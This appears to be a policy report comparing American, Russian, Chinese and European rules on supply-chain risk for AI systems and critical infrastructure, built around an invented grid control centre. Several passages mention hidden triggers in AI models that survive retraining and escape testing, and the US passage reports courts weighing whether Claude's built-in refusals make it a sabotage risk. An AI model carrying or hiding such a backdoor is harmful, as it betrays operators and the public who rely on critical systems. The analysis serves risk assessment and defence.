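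On 27 August 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim at summary judgment, without a trial. The supply-chain risk designation she reviewed rested on Section 3252, which Congress passed over a decade ago to protect military systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

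She also found that the department had broken the law's procedures, because it had not shown that it considered milder measures and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. She found that the actions unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She cited, among other evidence, that Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and that the day after the designation he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all business with the company.

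Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that the president's directive violated the separation of powers and dismissing claims against several agencies. She also said that the department may choose another AI supplier.

A month later the department won in the other court, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld its exclusion of Claude under Section 4713, which is part of the 2018 Act. Section 4713 lets the head of a single agency exclude a supplier without going through the council. The agency must normally give notice first, but it may delay the notice in urgent cases.

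Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The majority noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it a fair chance to object afterwards. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

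| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Systems protected | National security systems | Covered information technology more broadly |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required in advance unless the case is urgent |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The different wording explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also saw the same events differently. Lin found that the best-known refusals happened because a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic's chief executive had told the department he had no objection to the overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority, however, considered these incidents good reasons for doubt.

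Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The panel seems to have delayed the effect of its ruling (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

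Critics say the D.C. Circuit read the law too broadly. CCIA, a technology industry group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might make them a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary even though the legislative record points to a different kind of threat.

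The government has a stronger case on some points than Lin's ruling suggests. A commander needs to know that a tool will work, and a developer's general principles can cause it to refuse in ways nobody predicted. Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence about pre-deployment testing largely because the government offered nothing against it, although such tests can easily miss a hidden trigger.

However, that weakness applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic differed by openly refusing two uses, which is weak evidence of whether it would secretly sabotage a customer. A buyer can deal with an open refusal by testing the model on the tasks it needs, negotiating the terms or choosing a competitor. The department was entitled to choose a competitor, and could have done so without calling Anthropic a security risk.

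If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, "supply-chain risk" in American law will include a supplier's declared limits on the use of its own product as well as hidden tampering. Assessors should distinguish between the two, because an American company on a federal exclusion list may only have lost a contract dispute. Its listing is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than it would otherwise be. The dispute also shows why a facility abroad should read a developer's terms of use before relying on its model.

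## Requiring domestic products: Russia and China

The United States lists what a facility may not use, while Russia lists the products that a critical facility may use and treats the rest as exceptions. China does both. Under a domestic-products rule, officials do not have to judge each foreign supplier, but the rule only works if the country can make what its facilities need and if its definition of "domestic" accounts for who controls the product.

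### Russia's software registers

President Vladimir Putin signed Decree 166 on 30 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It barred state-owned companies and some utilities from buying foreign software for significant facilities, meaning those with one of the three categories under Law 187-FZ, unless an authorised agency approved. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* slightly overstates this by calling the decree a complete ban on buying foreign software. From January 2025, the decree also barred these companies and utilities, as well as state bodies, from using foreign software in significant facilities.

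A ban on foreign software requires a definition of Russian software. Since 2016 the digital ministry has kept a register of Russian-owned software. The Russia Program, a US-based research group, notes that the original criteria allowed any amount of open-source code, whatever its country of origin. In 2021 registration also became a condition for a tax exemption, and companies rushed to register products. Many of them changed their legal structure instead of writing new code.

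A law in force since 1 March 2026 added three more registers, which the law firm KKMP describes in *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта* (2026). One covers programs that companies have written for their own use. Another covers "trusted" software, which must meet stricter criteria. The third lists companies that have agreed with the government to develop replacements for foreign software at their own expense. Any program in a critical facility must now be on the original register or the own-use one.

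To enter the trusted register, a program must already be on one of those two, and its owner must meet further conditions:

- Only the owner or Russian contractors may develop it, and the owner may not pay foreigners for development or for rights connected with it.
- The owner must be able to build and test it in an isolated environment in Russia, with full access to the source code.
- Updates need the user's consent and may come only from servers in Russia.
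- The owner must fix a flaw within 30 days of its appearance in the state's public database of threats.
- An accredited testing centre must confirm that the program meets the requirements.

Suppose the invented control centre were in Russia. Its AI tool comes from a domestic vendor, so it might well qualify for the original register. It would fail the test for trusted software, because the vendor pays a foreign subcontractor to maintain it at night. The test's criteria work well here because they identify a foreign link that a check of the vendor's nationality would miss.

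The 30-day limit is less strict than it sounds, because the clock starts only when the flaw enters the database. A vendor that worked on a fix for months and published it together with the public notice, as Nvidia did with its container toolkit, would meet the deadline.

The main incentive to qualify comes from public purchasing. *Trusted software will be given priority in public procurement* (goszakupki.tatarstan.ru, 2026) describes a rule under which, if even one bid offers trusted software, every registered product without that status counts as foreign in that tender. If three Russian companies offer alarm software and only one has trusted status, the other two compete as if they were selling imports. The rule could also leave a buyer with only one serious bidder, especially in a narrow field such as grid control.

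Digital minister Maksut Shadaev said in November 2026 that software developed with generative AI would face no restrictions on entering Russia's register of domestic software (CNews, 2026). The American order against DeepSeek could be much stricter about AI-written code, depending on how broadly officials read it.

### Trusted complexes by 2030

Decree 166 also ordered the government to move significant facilities to trusted hardware-software complexes, a legal category that covers equipment together with its software. The deadline is 1 January 2030. According to KKMP, the equipment must be on the industry ministry's register of Russian electronics, its software must meet the requirements for significant facilities, and any security functions must have approval from one of two state agencies, FSTEC or the FSB.

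The first condition matters most for AI servers, and it relies on a list of products that the ministry accepts as Russian-made. A factory that assembles boards to a foreign design can get its products listed if it does enough of the work in Russia.

The Russian government has struggled to get owners to switch to domestic products. In April 2026 it was preparing fines of 300,000 to 700,000 roubles for companies that miss the deadlines for adopting Russian software and trusted complexes, according to ibtrans.ru's *Минцифры готовит штрафы до 700 тысяч рублей* (2026). Those fines are far below the price of a server with eight accelerators, so a company concerned only with money would pay them. The digital development ministry had earlier considered fines linked to revenue, which would have been much harder to ignore. Companies also complained that without a clear method for taking inventory,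 they could be fined over systems whose status was in dispute.

The ministry says more than two thirds of significant facilities in government bodies and companies had moved to domestic software by March 2025. The figure is reliable only if the registers it is based on are accurate.

### FSTEC's rules for AI in state systems

FSTEC, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, sets technical rules for protecting government information. Its Order 117 took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced rules from 2013. According to ibtrans.ru's *С 1 марта 2026 г. обновляются Требования о защите информации* (2026), the order covers information systems of state bodies, state institutions and state unitary enterprises (companies without shares that the state owns outright). It therefore applies to a ministry's AI assistant but normally not to a private power company's.

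Two clauses deal with AI. One requires protection for a model, its data, its parameters and the processes around it. The other requires statistical criteria for recognising unreliable answers, and a procedure for responding to them. The second clause is a sensible control on ordinary errors, but it would do little against sabotage of a single alarm, which would barely change the statistics.

FSTEC followed the order with a methodological document on 12 April 2026, and an industry consortium has used both texts to develop a test method. In *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ*, Anton Basharin of Swordfish Security, who leads one of the consortium's working groups, describes 117 requirements covering nine stages of a system's life. Testers check, among other things, whether someone has poisoned the training data, whether a pretrained model is safe to build on, and whether each version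 has a valid signature.

Nobody is likely to test all 117 requirements every time, so the method lists about 25 as most important. Basharin estimates that software can do 70 to 80 percent of the work. People have to do the rest, including approving data sources and staging multi-step attacks. The method does not yet include levels of trust or a profile for critical infrastructure, but both are planned.

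The consortium draws freely on foreign work, including NIST's framework for managing AI risks. It suggests free tools from Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM alongside Russian commercial ones. This probably improves the tests, but it also shows that a country can require domestic products and still depend on foreign expertise to check them.

### The AI law of July 2026

Russia's new AI law is much narrower than the draft published in March 2026. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted it on 8 July. Putin signed it, and the government published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

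The March draft had three categories of model: sovereign, national and trusted. State bodies and enterprises would have had to use only trusted models in their significant facilities. To become trusted, a model would have needed confirmation that it met the security requirements of FSTEC and the FSB, including a check for vulnerabilities and undeclared functions. The draft also allowed bans on models that process data abroad.

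Parliament removed the trusted category and the provision on cross-border AI. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) adds that the final law covers only "large foundation models", which have at least a billion parameters and can do many different tasks. In the invented centre, the law would probably cover the language model that sorts alarms but not a small program that only forecasts demand.

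The sovereign and national categories survived.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under Russian control | A company under Russian control |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Training | The developer must be able to repeat all of it | No such requirement |
| Where it runs | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Russian-owned data centres in Russia |
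| Could it start from a Chinese open-weight model? | No | Yes |

Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of foreign models that a national model could build on. The invented centre's Chinese model, with its extra training on local alarm records, might therefore qualify as a national model, depending on which "essential characteristics" the government decides a Russian developer must control. If these include the model's structure, retraining another company's model might not be enough.

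National status would provide little assurance that a model has not been sabotaged. A hidden trigger from the original developer can survive further training, and the law's conformity check concerns Russian legislation and "traditional spiritual and moral values". The law requires developers to take measures to secure their models but does not list them. Parliament also dropped the category of trusted models, the only one that depended on examining a model for hidden functions. FSTEC's Order 117 fills part of this gap for state systems.

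The sovereign category is stronger evidence of control, because a developer who can repeat the whole training process knows what went into it. But the location rule concerns who owns the data centre, not who made its chips, so a sovereign model could apparently run on American accelerators.

Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, but the rules on the two categories start on 1 March 2027. The government can then require certain facilities to use only those categories. Existing systems are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). A company with a Chinese model on its own server could therefore have more than five years to replace it.

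Much still depends on by-laws. Vedomosti reported on 27 November that the digital ministry had drafted a package of them. A day earlier, SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reported that the ministry wanted to make Russian AI compulsory in four fields. In June, according to CNews, the government dropped the idea of a general ban on foreign models, so it seems to have decided to require Russian AI for sensitive uses and allow a free choice elsewhere. According to a Duma notice, the chamber's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said that deputies would return to the main provisions before the end of the year.

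The government justifies the law on grounds of safety and independence. According to Interfax's summary, the law's explanatory note cites the need to protect people and the state when AI is in use and to speed up domestic development. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to support Russian AI in critically important fields. Russia's foreign suppliers withdrew in 2022, which makes the argument for independence easy to understand.

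### A critique from inside the industry

Ivan Pokrovsky runs the Association of Developers and Manufacturers of Electronics, a Russian trade body. In *Как перейти к доверенным ПАК?* (2026), he supports the aim of Decree 166 but argues that the current rules will not achieve it. He writes that developers, customers and regulators all accept that the two registers are full of products built on foreign hardware and software platforms. A facility could therefore satisfy the 2030 rule and still depend on foreign technology as much as before.

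His second complaint is about the choice between "trusted" and "untrusted". Since no product removes every risk, a total ban produces a growing list of exceptions for things nobody can do without, and the exceptions become the norm. He says this has already happened with foreign electronics in Russian weapons. Some domestic manufacturers find it cheaper to give up their domestic status, avoid the checks, and sell their goods as products with no Russian equivalent.

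Pokrovsky also thinks the rules for trusted complexes try to cover too much. Security and reliability requirements differ so much between a hospital and a power station that nobody can agree on a common standard. He would leave those requirements to the existing regulators and judge a complex only by how far Russian engineers control its design, support and future development.

He would measure this on a four-level scale. Level 1 requires software of Russian origin that also runs on Russian processors. He likes the processor condition because it would exclude relabeled foreign programs. Level 2 requires Russian-designed hardware modules, such as the main circuit board. Level 3 requires a Russian-designed processor, and level 4 requires that processor to be built from trusted Russian circuit blocks. Digits after the decimal point show where production takes place.

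If the invented centre were in Russia, its server could move up the scale as follows. Each row includes the improvements in the rows above it, except those it replaces.

| Change to the server | Level |
|---|---|
| Chinese-assembled board, foreign software and model | None |
| Russian software that also runs on Russian processors | 1 |
| A local factory assembles the same foreign board design | 1 |
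| Board designed and made in Russia, with an American processor | 2.1 |
| Processor designed in Russia and made abroad | 3.0 |
| The same processor, packaged, tested and marked in Russia | 3.0.1 |
| The same processor, made entirely in Russia | 3.1 |
| Processor built from Russian circuit blocks | 4 |

The third row shows the difference from the official system. Local assembly can qualify a server for the electronics register, but it does not raise the server's level, because the local factory cannot redesign the board if a chip on it becomes unavailable.

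The scale does not fit an AI server well. Pokrovsky means the processor that runs the operating system and programs, but in this server eight American accelerators do most of the arithmetic. On a simple reading, a server with a Russian board and a Russian processor would be at level 3, yet the language model would stop if the accelerators failed. An assessor would do better to grade the accelerator cards separately and report both results, which here would be level 3 for the server and no level for the cards.

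Pokrovsky argues that production is secondary because designers handle security and reliability, while a lack of factories only delays expansion. This understates the foundry's power, since its employees can alter a chip without the designer's help. It also understates the effect of a long dispute, in which a facility needs new chips just to replace those that fail.

The Russian companies MCST and Baikal Electronics designed processors at home and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. TSMC suspended shipments after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Taiwan then banned exports of modern processors to Russia. The Russia Program reports that more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors remained stranded in Taiwan. The Russian government looked into using the Chinese foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling because they feared American sanctions.

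### The price of Russian processors

Pokrovsky estimates that more than 99 percent of the processors in Russian data centres and telecoms networks are American. Russian designs are roughly 10 to 15 years behind, depending on the type, so they would match what Western companies sold between about 2011 and 2016. Such a processor could easily run the invented centre's fixed alarm rules, but it would probably run a large language model too slowly to help during a storm.

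He thinks industry can deliver level 2.1 by 2030, at least for new projects, without owners spending more. But American companies hold almost the whole processor market, so Russian designers cannot earn enough to develop better processors, and he wants the state to subsidise selected projects. He estimates that this would cost about 25 billion roubles a year, based on the wages of everyone working on the design and adoption of Russian processors and excluding the cost of a modern chip factory. More money would not help for now, because there are not enough engineers.

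Pokrovsky accepts that this would slow AI adoption, but writes that there is no need to hurry a digital project if it increases dependence on foreign developers. His association's members would receive many of the orders and subsidies he recommends, so his confidence that they can meet demand deserves some caution. His account of the registers is more credible, since he is criticising a system that gives many Russian manufacturers an easy advantage. The Russia Program reaches a similar conclusion from a very different political position.

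### From Western to Chinese dependence

Russian AI developers have largely solved their problem with Western suppliers by using Chinese models. The clearest case is T-Bank, a large private bank, which built its T-lite and T-Pro language models on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and moved to Qwen 3 for T-Pro 2.0. According to The Russia Program, the bank says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch. A fully sovereign model could therefore cost up to ten times as much, and it might not work as well.

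According to the same analysis, models from Yandex and Sber, two of Russia's largest technology developers, are reportedly also retrained Chinese models. The evidence for this claim is weaker than for T-Bank, which names Qwen in its model descriptions.

Other software shows a similar shift. In a 2024 study by the Russian company K2 Cyber Security, 30 percent of companies said that replacing imports had in practice meant moving from Western products to Chinese ones. *Russia’s Digital Tech Isolationism*, a study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, also found that Russia was becoming more digitally dependent on China and had succeeded more with its own software than with its own hardware.

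Running a Chinese open-weight model on a Russian server protects the user from suddenly losing access, but not from a hidden trigger in the model. Russia may judge a Chinese attack unlikely while the two governments cooperate. But a control system can stay in use for twenty years, and good relations between states often end sooner.

The Russia Program's paper argues that Washington should release more open models of its own to keep some influence in Russia, and stressing the drift towards China supports that case. Its main examples are easy to check, however. The Russian law also allows a national model to contain this kind of foreign component.

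### China's cybersecurity reviews

China has a far larger electronics industry than Russia and can choose more freely what to exclude. Its main legal tool is the cybersecurity review. Under the Cybersecurity Review Measures, which took their present form in February 2022, an operator of critical infrastructure must assess the national security risks before it buys network products or services. If the purchase could affect national security, the operator must apply for a review to an office within the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The products and services covered include servers, large storage devices, databases, cloud services and security equipment.

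The reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt the facility or to steal its data, and whether supplies could stop for "political, diplomatic or trade" reasons. The operator must get its supplier to promise not to take user data illegally, take control of the equipment, or cut off supplies or support without good reason.

A first review normally takes up to 30 working days and can be extended by 15. If the agencies involved disagree, a special procedure can add 90 working days or more. Officials can also open a review themselves, as they did in the best-known case.

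### The Micron decision

On 31 March 2023, the CAC announced a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 21 May, it said that Micron's products had "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems that created a major risk to the supply chain of China's critical infrastructure. It told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying the products.

Like the American officials who banned Acronis, the CAC did not say what the problems were, so outside engineers cannot test the claim. A solid-state drive contains a small processor and firmware, and altered firmware could corrupt or copy data. A plain memory chip gives an attacker much less to work with, but the decision covered Micron's products in general.

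The timing suggests that trade played a part. The United States had imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, and Micron was an easy target because South Korean and Chinese companies could replace much of what it sold. The US Commerce Department said the restrictions on Micron had no basis in fact. The CAC said the review was necessary for national security and that China welcomed foreign companies that obeyed its laws. The CAC did not publish its findings, so the decision may have been a response to a real flaw, retaliation, or both.

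China's order against Micron stopped critical operators from buying its chips but did not require anyone to remove chips already installed. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had not recovered from the ban.

### Limits on foreign AI chips and software

China's rules for AI chips are less formal. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips in new projects. Owners of projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide.

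The rule could apply widely. According to Reuters, Chinese AI data centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most data centres in the country had received some public support. As reported, the rule does not cover private companies that build with their own money.

In January 2026 Reuters reported that the Chinese authorities had told companies in China to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Officials were concerned that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. This argument is stronger than the one China made publicly against Micron, because security software needs extensive access to the computers it protects, often sends data to its maker, and receives frequent updates. The United States gave much the same reasons for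 removing Kaspersky's software.

For ordinary government computers, China uses lists that are closer to the Russian registers. A state testing body publishes lists of processors and operating systems it considers "safe and reliable", and the Financial Times reported in March 2024 that government agencies had been told in purchasing guidelines to choose from them. The lists included no products from Intel, AMD or Microsoft. Some approved processors still use instruction sets from Intel or the British company Arm, so approved designs are not always entirely Chinese.

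Document 79, a separate instruction from 2022, required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027, according to The Wall Street Journal. Both this instruction and the review system would apply to a Chinese grid operator.

China's policy differs from Russia's mainly in its secrecy. A Russian vendor can read the 30-day rule and prepare for it, but much of China's policy reaches companies as instructions that outsiders learn about from leaks. This lets Beijing adjust a limit or deny that it exists without changing a law. Buyers may install foreign chips in good faith and later have to remove them.

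China defends these limits because it fears that foreign technology could be used for spying and that its supply could be cut off. The NSA's past interception of network equipment gives China grounds to fear spying. Since 2022 Washington has repeatedly changed which AI chips China may buy, so a data centre built around Nvidia's products could lose access to replacements at short notice. The CAC questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in 2025 as part of the same policy. The evidence for the supply risk is stronger because the American export rules are public.

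### What the limits cost China

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on 6 November 2026, estimates that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips needed roughly 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same amount of text. It also reported that some local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. These subsidies shift electricity costs from the data centres' owners to the public.

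China's domestic limits caused only part of this gap. American export controls would keep the most advanced chips out of China even if Beijing welcomed them. The domestic limits add to the gap by depriving Chinese companies of foreign chips that the American controls still allow them to buy, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of that loss.

Chinese chips are already good enough for some important work. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' questions is easier to spread over many modest chips than training a large model is, so this does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for every purpose.

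Chinese chips sold as domestic may also contain foreign parts. In 2025 the Canadian research company TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator and found silicon from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. A Chinese facility that bought the 910C to avoid relying on foreign suppliers would still have depended on foreign factories for replacements. Huawei says that its newer Ascend 950 uses memory of its own design.

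The burden of requiring domestic products depends heavily on the size of the system. A developer that trains leading models needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so any shortage affects it, while the hypothetical centre needs only eight. If the centre were in China and domestic accelerators were half as fast, it could buy 16, pay for more electricity and find room for another server. Its engineers would also have to adapt the software, since Huawei's chips do not run Nvidia's drivers, and then repeat their tests on the new hardware.

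In Russia, the same centre could not make that exchange because no domestic factory produces a comparable accelerator. It could import Chinese cards, if Huawei would sell them, or buy American ones through intermediaries at a higher price. The Russia Program describes such grey-market supplies as realistic but unstable. They also pass through several unknown sellers, which makes tampering or counterfeiting more likely than in an ordinary purchase.

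## Certification and supplier rules in the European Union, Britain and India

Most countries trade too much with China to shut out its products altogether. The European Union, Britain and India mostly set security requirements for products and facilities regardless of where the equipment comes from, and restrict only suppliers they judge to be risky. A European control room can therefore keep a Chinese component if someone takes responsibility for its security, although a proposal now before EU lawmakers could change that.

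### How current EU law would treat the invented control centre

If the invented control centre is in an EU country and a domestic vendor still supplies its AI tool, three EU laws are relevant. None of them requires the model or the server board to be European.

The AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. The alarm sorter probably qualifies, since an overlooked alarm could endanger people, but a program that only forecasts demand probably doesn't. A high-risk system must be able to resist attempts to change its behaviour through poisoned training data, a tampered model or misleading inputs.

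These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but negotiators have agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. The provisional deal needed formal approval, so an operator should confirm the date in the EU's Official Journal. A private company's tool already in service when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. AI used only for defence or national security is outside the Act, so a military command centre may not have to comply.

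The vendor must write the technical documentation and, for this type of system, check its own compliance without an outside laboratory. It therefore has to vouch for a Chinese model whose training data it has never seen, and developers of most open models are exempt from supplying the documentation that would help it do so.

The centre must assign competent people to oversee the tool. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months, which would help investigators reconstruct a misplaced alarm. The centre could also take on the vendor's duties by accident, because the law may treat it as the system's provider if it retrains the model in a way the vendor's assessment did not foresee.

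The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, so it applies to both the board and the tool. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, check the components they buy in, ship products without known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must also compile an SBOM, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, which make up 35 of the invented tool's 400 packages.

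One part of this Act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The 2025 flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit would not have triggered this duty because there were no known attacks using it.

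The NIS2 Directive applies to the centre itself. It requires energy companies and other important organisations to manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers. The centre has to consider each direct supplier's weaknesses, the quality of its products and its security practices. Senior managers must approve the measures, and fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

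Because of the word "direct", a review could stop at the centre's own contracts and miss the foreign subcontractor that maintains the invented tool at night, since that subcontractor works for the vendor. Enforcement has also been uneven. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and the Commission was still pursuing 19 of them in May 2025.

| | Who documents what | Who checks | Can the Chinese model and board stay? |
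|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Vendor: design, data, tests and risks. Centre: logs | The vendor first, then national authorities | Yes, if the vendor can show that the whole system is secure enough |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor and board maker: risks, components and updates | Usually the maker first, then national authorities. Some sensitive products need an outside assessor | Yes, if the products meet the requirements |
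| NIS2 | Centre: its own security measures and its review of suppliers | The national cyber authority | Yes, if the centre manages the risk |

### The proposed rules on high-risk suppliers

These laws deal mainly with technical flaws. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would also address "non-technical" risks, such as a foreign government using a supplier to spy on its customers or disrupt them. Freshfields' *Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, divides the main procedure into five steps:

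1. The Commission or at least three member states ask a group of national cyber authorities to assess a particular supply chain.
2. The Commission designates countries that pose "serious and structural" risks.
3. It identifies the "key ICT assets" in a sector, meaning the information and communications technology that most needs protection.
4. It lists high-risk suppliers, which are those based in a designated country or controlled from one.
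5. It bans their components from the key assets or orders milder safeguards.

As evidence for the second step in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission would consider whether a country requires companies to report software and hardware flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021. A government that receives these reports early could use the flaws before customers have a patch. The EU's own 24-hour reporting rule applies only once an attacker is using the flaw, so it would not meet this criterion.

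Member states have apparently dropped the second step for fear of Chinese retaliation, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) and Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (2026), which both cite Politico. Kitson adds that regulators would assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove equipment.

That change leaves a gap in the draft because the fourth step relies on the second. Lawmakers may be able to fill it with the draft's emergency procedure, which lets the Commission ban components from a single foreign-controlled company, but only if the company poses a significant risk to economic or social activity in at least three member states. The Commission must give the company a hearing first.

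None of this is law yet. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that several governments have questioned whether the EU has the legal power to act. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) gives a provisional timetable, with the European Parliament voting in March 2027. Parliament and the governments must then agree on a text, and a new risk assessment can take six months, so a ban covering grid control rooms seems unlikely before 2028.

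Such a ban would affect the invented centre's board only if the AI server counted as a key asset and the board's maker was on the list. The centre could argue that the server is not essential, because operators can switch the tool off and work from the ordinary alarm display. But AI hardware has few suppliers, which would weaken the centre's case because dependence on a limited number of suppliers is one of the Commission's criteria. It is also unclear whether the Chinese model's parameter file still counts as the original developer's component after the centre has retrained it.

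The milder safeguards might matter more. They include bans on remote processing from abroad, limits on outsourcing, vetted maintenance staff, and independent audits of measures such as hardware testing and disabled remote access. The centre's redrawn connections would already satisfy several of these rules, but its old arrangement with the night-time subcontractor would probably break them.

A utility with a worldwide turnover of €400 million could be fined up to €28 million for using a banned component, €8 million for ignoring most of the other safeguards and €4 million for failing to give information about suppliers. Inspectors could also demand a machine-readable list of every component, including the indirect dependencies that the Cyber Resilience Act lets a manufacturer leave out.

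### Certification as an alternative to a ban

Certification lets a foreign supplier earn trust with evidence. Under the EU's existing scheme, which follows the international Common Criteria method, the maker writes down what its product should protect and against whom. An accredited laboratory then tests those claims, and a certification body issues a certificate if the product passes. A buyer without the means to take a firewall apart can rely on the result, whatever the maker's nationality.

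Certification works best for a stable product with a narrow function. A certificate normally covers a particular version, so one issued for a clean release of SolarWinds' Orion would not have covered the infected update that followed. Laboratory tests tend to miss hidden triggers in both chips and AI models. Certification also does not make a product easier to replace if its supplier's government bans exports.

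The usual complaint in Europe is that certification takes too long. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reports that the EU had formally adopted only one certification scheme since 2019, while those for cloud services, 5G and digital identity had stalled. A German industry position paper, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, calls the system slow, bureaucratic and costly.

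The cloud scheme led to an argument about sovereignty. An early draft would have made foreign cloud companies form joint ventures with European ones. According to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*, under a later draft they would only have had to provide information, such as where they store data. The change matters to a ministry that rents computing power from an American company, because the ministry could know that its data are in Frankfurt without knowing what the company would do if Washington ordered it to hand them over.

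The Commission has responded to the complaint about speed by proposing a default deadline of 12 months for new schemes, according to *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal. Certification would remain voluntary, but the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL warns that it must not become a condition of market access in practice, which could happen if every large buyer asked for a certificate.

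The proposal would also weaken certification as an alternative to bans. The Commission's draft bars high-risk suppliers from holding EU certificates and requires authorities to withdraw any existing ones. A Chinese product could pass every test and still lose its certificate because of who owns the maker. One argument for the rule is that the owner could order a harmful update after testing. But certification would then depend on ownership as well as engineering, and a buyer would need to know which had caused a refusal.

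### Britain: a voluntary code and a bill on critical suppliers

Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that spring, and into a European Standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026.

Under the part on supply chains, an operator may choose a poorly documented model but must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. The invented centre could keep its Chinese model on these terms. It would have to explain why no better-documented model did the job, and cite the fixed alarm classes and the model's lack of control over breakers. To write this down, someone would at least have to decide what happens if the model goes wrong.

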